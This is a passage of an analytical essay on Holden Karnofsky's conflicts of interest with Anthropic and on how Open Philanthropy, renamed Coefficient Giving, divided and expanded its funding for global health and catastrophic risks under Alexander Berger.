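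Staff who investigate grants must still disclose relevant relationships internally before anyone approves the grant. In a later summary of its conflict of interest rules, Open Philanthropy said that these staff keep a list of their relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The legal team then decides what each conflict requires, which can be disclosure to the people who approve the grant, an independent reviewer, or recusal. The summary's examples of conflicts include an employee being married to an executive at a grantee.

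These rules are reasonable for a programme officer but harder to apply to a chief executive, because the people handling the conflict work for the person who has it. Outsiders also can't check how well the rules work unless they know which grants involved a conflict.

Karnofsky replied that he planned to be highly transparent about his own conflict. He regularly disclosed it at the start of meetings if he wasn't sure the other person knew, and he had often mentioned it on his blog, Cold Takes. This is a good answer about his own conduct, and he discloses much more than most people do. But he did not defend or reconsider the 2017 policy, which Ofer had also criticized.

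He also said that he might only advise on standards, with no formal powers, or might decide that the conflict ruled out working in the area at all. He expected many people employed by AI companies to advise on standards, and he thought their conflict, though "more direct" than his, could not be a reason to exclude them from the conversation.

Ofer also worried that conflicts of interest mostly work through bias and self-deception. Disclosure gives listeners a reason to be careful, but it does little to correct the speaker's own judgement. And a listener who knows less about AI than Karnofsky may have no good way to decide how much to discount what he says.

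### Whether the conflict matters more in policy

When Karnofsky announced the move to Carnegie, Adam Scholl replied that leaving a funder made sense, but that the conflict seemed "more alarming" if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused. He asked whether Karnofsky was doing anything about this, such as selling the equity.

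One argument for Scholl's view is that a grantmaker can hand a particular grant to a colleague, whereas almost any serious proposal about AI policy affects Anthropic, which leaves a policy scholar nothing narrow enough to recuse himself from. On the other hand, a funder can decide who gets money, while a visiting scholar has to persuade people. Handing off particular grants also does not fully remove the conflict for a large AI safety funder, because its whole portfolio affects Anthropic, including its choices about whether to support groups that campaign for a pause.

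In his answer of 13 May 2024, Karnofsky stressed that the Carnegie post gave him no authority over grants or other significant resources, apart from his own time and his ability to analyse and argue. That was true of the post, though he was still on Open Philanthropy's board. His answer also doesn't address Scholl's worry about influence through argument.

Karnofsky said his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of her equity. It was her decision, and because the shares carried important voting rights, giving them all up could affect how Anthropic was governed. He also thought giving them up would make little difference to the conflict of interest, since he could not claim to be impartial about a company whose president was his wife, "equity or no".

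This last point seems right, but it suggests that the conflict is even harder to remove than Scholl supposed. It does not show that the money is unimportant. The voting rights are a reason not to give up the whole stake and a weaker reason not to sell part of it. They are no reason to keep the OpenAI shares, unless those carried similar rights, which he did not claim.

He also argued that nearly everything he advocated would reduce the expected value of the equity, if it had any effect, and he made a point of telling people that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him. Arguing against one's own financial interest is some evidence of good faith, but the effect of a policy on Anthropic's value depends on what would have happened otherwise. A voluntary commitment to pause under certain conditions leaves the company worse off than having no rules. But if the commitment prevents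 a stricter law, as Ofer feared self-regulation might, the company could be better off. Karnofsky did support stricter laws, and he did not expect everyone to find his argument reassuring.

### Carnegie and the move to Anthropic

In September 2024, Carnegie published Karnofsky's paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, about the kind of promise that responsible scaling policies contain. Like METR, Karnofsky suggested an escape clause under which a company might stop complying if a developer outside the arrangement was close to building more capable models.

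Around the same time, he began spending "a lot of time" advising Anthropic on its responsible scaling policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled that this started about a year after the company first adopted the policy, which would be around September 2024. He was advising his wife's company on the kind of commitment he was writing about as a think tank scholar. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Holden Karnofsky* page discloses the marriage and his financial exposure to both companies but does not mention the advisory work. A policymaker reading his paper would probably have wanted to know about that too.

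Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, and Mathews and Goldman reported it in February after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed that he was a "member of technical staff" working on the responsible scaling policy and other safety planning for highly advanced AI. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, not to his wife. By the standard he set out in March 2023, his conflict of interest was now more direct.

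In February 2025, a month after he arrived, Karnofsky started pushing for the revision that Anthropic released a year later, and he took significant responsibility for the change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments it was now abandoning, though Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 on proposals for commitments of this kind.

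The revision is the clearest exception to his claim that his proposals would lower the value of the equity. By his own account, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. Removing that requirement presumably made Anthropic more valuable, so he could no longer cite the financial cost to himself as a reason to trust his judgement. It may still have been the right decision. Karnofsky was concerned about distorted risk assessments, and he also argued that a pause by one company would achieve little while its competitors carried on.

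Financial interest played a surprisingly small part in the debate that followed. One commenter was astonished that people could write such long responses without mentioning it. Karnofsky did want the outside experts who would review Anthropic's risk reports to have no equity in the company and, more broadly, no connections that could create a real or apparent conflict of interest. He would not meet these requirements himself, and he has never suggested that he would.

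### The board seat

Karnofsky is no longer on Open Philanthropy's board. An undated copy of the organisation's "Who We Are" page kept by LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organisations, lists him on the boards of both the company whose staff recommend grants and an affiliated research nonprofit. A later version of Open Philanthropy's governance page, from before the organisation changed its name, lists him on neither board.

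Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* now lists Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Berger as the company's board. Rakesh Mehta takes Hassenfeld's place on the nonprofit's.

He must have left after 29 April 2024 and before the name change, but none of these pages gives a date. The date matters because he joined Anthropic during that period. If he was still a director in January 2025, he was helping to govern one of the largest funders of AI safety while working for an AI company that many of its grantees study or criticise.

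### Anthropic's plan to go public

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Daniela Amodei as president and co-founder, so the family tie is the same as in 2023. But the filing weakens Karnofsky's argument about voting rights.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a separate class of share, Class F. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which will run the company once enough founders have left. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities.

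If Mowshowitz is right, Daniela Amodei could probably donate most of her other shares with less effect on who controls Anthropic than Karnofsky feared in 2024. Once the shares trade publicly, they should also be easier to sell, as Scholl suggested. But even if she gave all of them away, she would still be the company's president and share control of it with the other founders.

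## Open Philanthropy with Alexander Berger as sole chief executive

In July 2023 Open Philanthropy's board made Berger sole chief executive, a job he had been doing since Karnofsky's leave began in March. Emily Oehlsen became managing director of Berger's old half of the organisation, Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW). Karnofsky announced both appointments on 27 July but did not name anyone to run the other half, which he was giving up.

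Oehlsen had joined as a research fellow in April 2021 and had effectively been running GHW since about the start of the leave. The other half, Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR), had no head of its own until early 2024, when Berger announced in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that Howie Lempel would be its interim managing director, in a role parallel to Oehlsen's. Lempel had led Open Philanthropy's first work on such risks in 2014 and later ran two of its major grantees, 80,000 Hours and Effective Ventures UK. He and Berger wanted to try the arrangement before making it permanent.

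Eric Parrie, who had run a COVID testing organisation in Colorado, became managing director for operations. Jasmine Dhaliwal, a former British diplomat, had been Berger's chief of staff since August. Berger now oversaw both portfolios and could compare them and overrule either side.

### The year without a head of GCR

A staff member wrote in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer thread for job applicants, that by October 2023 the AI teams no longer reported to Karnofsky and he did not approve grants. This was clearer than anything in the announcement of his new post, but few people outside the field would have seen it, which may be why the confusion about his role lasted until he left for Carnegie.

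In Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra named the four people running the GCR teams that month. Cotra led technical AI safety, Luke Muehlhauser AI governance and policy, Andrew Snyder-Beattie biosecurity, and Claire Zabel capacity building, which meant bringing people into the field. Zabel also oversaw the biosecurity team by early 2024.

None of the announcements names the person above them, but it was most likely Berger. He was the only chief executive, and his responsibilities were "increasing significantly" because of Karnofsky's leave, according to Open Philanthropy's advertisement for a chief of staff. Berger also blamed his own "under-investment" in GCR hiring for almost missing Lempel, whom he approached only because Muehlhauser told him that Lempel was thinking about his next job. If so, Berger supervised the GCR teams directly for almost a year, while they were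 taking on FTX's former grantees and public interest in AI was surging.

### From Longtermism to Global Catastrophic Risks

The portfolio also changed its name in 2023. Staff explained in the Open Philanthropy thread that people don't need a longtermist philosophy to work on AI risks or pandemics. They chose the new name after a survey, though the organisation had used it as early as 2015, and they did not expect it to change the strategy. The team formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" became GCR Capacity Building.

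The new name fit a change in the argument for the work. Moskovitz had already argued for more spending on existential risks without relying on longtermist assumptions. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few decades, many people alive now are at risk. Berger, who had spent his career on the health of living people, could accept that argument without taking a view on the value of the very long-run future.

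### What the funders took back

Berger worked more closely with Tuna and Moskovitz than he had before, and Tuna in particular wanted to be more involved. In March 2024 Berger warned that the couple's input would now shape some decisions that staff would recently have made on their own. He described this as a partial return to Open Philanthropy's early days, and thought the couple still deferred to staff appropriately.

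In March, Berger expected the GHW research team to choose one new programme that year. In June, Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) reported that Good Ventures was leaving a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. The funders could stop the expansion even though staff had spent a decade researching which causes to enter.

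They did not stop it completely. By March 2025 Open Philanthropy was about to name someone to direct at least $30 million over three years towards economic growth in poorer countries, and another donor, the Livelihood Impact Fund, had agreed to contribute. Still, Berger had authority over more of the staff than either chief executive had had since 2021, and the staff were deciding less on their own.

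### Whether a chief executive from the health side would cut GCR

When Jack Malde raised this worry in a comment on Karnofsky's announcement of his leave, Moskovitz predicted higher spending on catastrophic risks and called Malde's picture of Berger an oversimplification.

Malde had a point about Berger's initial views. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalled that he had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. But as chief executive, he could only recommend how to divide the money, and Tuna and Moskovitz decided. Moskovitz's reply was therefore closer to a statement of intent than a forecast, and the result is fairly weak evidence of what Berger would have done if the decision had been his.

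The review that led to the recommendation began at the end of 2022. Berger published the reasoning behind the recommendation in March 2024. He first argued that a fall in assets should affect GHW more than GCR because GHW's grants cluster near the bar. For example, if GHW had ten equal-sized grants worth between 1 and 1.2 times the old bar, and GCR had ten worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 times, a 30% rise in the bar would eliminate all ten GHW grants but only one GCR grant.

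The real portfolios fit this pattern less well. By Karnofsky's estimate, nearly half of recent longtermist money would have fallen below the new GCR bar, a large share for a portfolio whose grants are supposed to be widely spread. Berger's argument still holds if the bar rose very steeply, but Karnofsky could not say how far it had risen. Assets had also recovered about half of their losses by the time Berger wrote, so this reason was weaker than when the review began.

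The collapse of FTX was the next reason. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done by funding a field grows with the logarithm of the total, much as it assumes for personal income. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total funding, so halving the total doubles that value. Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for GCR had fallen by more than half, so it estimated that an extra dollar there would now do more than twice as much good.

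*F* was a forecast, though, and Berger called the earlier forecast of FTX's giving very wrong in hindsight, so part of the apparent doubling came from correcting that mistake. The formula also works in the other direction, so if the largest funder in a small field doubles its own spending, it uses up much of the gain.

New opportunities could prevent this. Berger estimated that the set of GCR grants above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, fast enough to more than double in two years, although there were early signs of a slowdown.

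The last part of the case was AI itself. The subject was receiving far more attention, but few other philanthropists were funding work on its catastrophic risks. New laws and government AI safety institutes suggested that there was more to achieve. Berger had also changed his mind about the importance of the problem. The speed of progress led him to expect more transformative outcomes, and so to put more weight on avoiding bad ones. Some of his colleagues had less reason to change their minds, because they had already expected breakthroughs like those of the previous two years.

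His views have shifted further since then. In the 2026 letter he admitted that he had started each of the last few years half-expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people who expected very powerful AI soon had made much better predictions than he had. He also noted that extrapolating from recent growth is how bubbles form.

### The outcome of the review

Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double GCR spending over the next few years while keeping the higher bar, provided it could find enough good grants. If the supply of good grants stopped growing, it would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and it had not decided which.

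Open Philanthropy planned to cut its funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year from 2023 through 2025. Berger gave two reasons besides the shortage of money: his staff had found causes with more leverage, such as advocacy for better health policy, and GiveWell had attracted other large donors, who were already funding many of its best opportunities. GHW's own programmes, including animal welfare and global health research, would keep their budgets or grow.

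So the largest reduction came in the portfolio that Berger had built, close to the opposite of what Malde had feared. The review also delayed some of that portfolio's work. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to run its work on lead poisoning in poorer countries, but it waited to see how the review would affect budgets. The work got its own budget line six months later. Berger counted this among several delays that each seemed reasonable but together were a mistake.

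### The shortage of grantmakers

Staffing was a bigger obstacle to doubling GCR than money. Grantmaking had grown much faster than programme staff, and by 2022 the average GCR employee was handling about three and a half times as much money as in 2019. Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly and given too few people a chance to lead. Until January 2024, three of the four most senior GCR programme leaders had been at the organisation for at least eight years and the fourth for five.

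Much of this lag dates from Karnofsky's time in charge. According to Cotra, all three people running technical AI safety grants left in 2021, and for a while Karnofsky handled the larger grants himself. Cotra took over in late 2022 and was almost immediately busy with grantees that FTX had left without money. Muehlhauser had delayed hiring because his strategy kept changing and he did not want to recruit people for jobs that might disappear. He told applicants in the Open Philanthropy thread that this was a mistake and that he should have started hiring by 2021.

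High standards also kept the teams small. Two staff members wrote that without the best few candidates in earlier rounds, they would probably have hired fewer people or nobody. One guessed that the standard had been somewhat too high. The round they were advertising had more than 20 openings, and Berger later expected it to produce ten to fifteen hires.

The shortage continued to hold back grants. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that a search for a senior outside expert to run technical AI safety had failed. Peter Favaloro, who had helped work out the health side's funding bar in 2022, took the job late in 2024. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to the area that year, a pace Berger called too slow. He also blamed the organization's disappointment with earlier research grants and its delay in noticing that more capable models were making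 such research more productive.

Cotra had put 2022 spending on technical AI safety at around $25 million, so spending had roughly doubled in two years. That was about the review's target for GCR as a whole, but Berger still thought it inadequate. The target seems to have been too modest, at least in this area.

### Spending since 2023

GCR grantmaking hardly rose in 2023. The clearest increase came in 2025, when technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. Favaloro's team had published a detailed list of the research it wanted to fund and changed the approval process to make it faster. Across all causes, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion that year, more than 50% above 2024.

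In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in GCR grants that year. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants outside GiveWell's charities totalled little more than $300 million, including science, farm animal welfare and other programmes as well as GCR. If the 2026 forecast is about right, GCR spending has more than tripled since 2022.

It is harder to tell whether the new grants all meet the higher bar, as the plan required. The spring announcement named "people, not funding" as the main bottleneck and said there were more promising opportunities than staff could evaluate. That suggests the organisation has not had to lower its standards to spend the money. But this was a recruitment notice, and people overwhelmed with applications may examine each one less closely. Each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. Two years after Berger hoped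 to catch up on hiring, the GCR teams were still "significantly understaffed", and AI companies were offering some of the same candidates millions of dollars a year.

Health funding has recovered too. For 2026, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations, then raised this to $1 billion. It called the increase a one-off surge, made because it expects much more philanthropic money for this work in future. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion this year. The GCR grants and the GiveWell commitment would use up all of that, so GiveWell will presumably spend some of its share later. The review's trade-off, less for GiveWell and more for catastrophic risks, has become much less severe because there is more money for both.

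### New donors and a new name

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its work as a funder and adviser for many donors, not only Good Ventures. In 2024 it had started its first pooled fund, which raised $104 million to fight lead poisoning. Donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the money the organisation raised or directed that year, and over $200 million in 2025.

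Donations for specific causes limit the chief executive in a different way from Tuna and Moskovitz's closer involvement. A donor who gives to reduce lead poisoning has not agreed to pay for AI safety, so Berger cannot move that money to wherever he thinks it would do the most good. Berger wrote that it was increasingly wrong to see the organisation as a single funder making decisions from the top, or to infer its leaders' priorities from how its grants were distributed.

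Some of the next donors may come from the AI industry. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of the two main recipients of new giving from the public offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Berger told him that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less of a personal stake in the rivalry between the two companies. Even if that is true today, a funder that pays people to scrutinise AI companies would find it harder to stay independent if much of its money came from those companies' shareholders.

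### Who leads the GCR work now

Lempel's interim appointment did not become permanent. By March 2025, only Berger and Oehlsen remained from the leadership team Berger had introduced a year earlier. Oehlsen, who had taken over biosecurity in mid-2024, was now adding AI as President and second-in-command. Tuna, the previous President, became Chair and kept the same responsibilities. Otis Reid succeeded Oehlsen at GHW, and Derek Hopf took over operations.

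Oehlsen still leads the GCR portfolio. George Rosenfeld, the deputy director, helps him and oversees technical AI safety and capacity building. Zabel leads preparations for the possibility that transformative AI arrives very soon. Caleb Watney, hired in 2026 as the first managing director of public policy, runs both the US AI policy work and a fund for economic growth and housing that grew out of GHW programmes, so the two portfolios are less clearly separated than in 2021. The two most senior executives both rose through the health side, and they have overseen the largest expansion of GCR spending in the organisation's history.

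Berger promised in 2024 to revisit the division of money before the end of 2026. Coefficient Giving has since made large changes to individual budgets, but it does not appear to have published a new overall division by early December. In a 2026 advertisement for GCR researchers, Coefficient Giving listed questions for them to study, including where to set the funding bar given likely investment returns and future fundraising.
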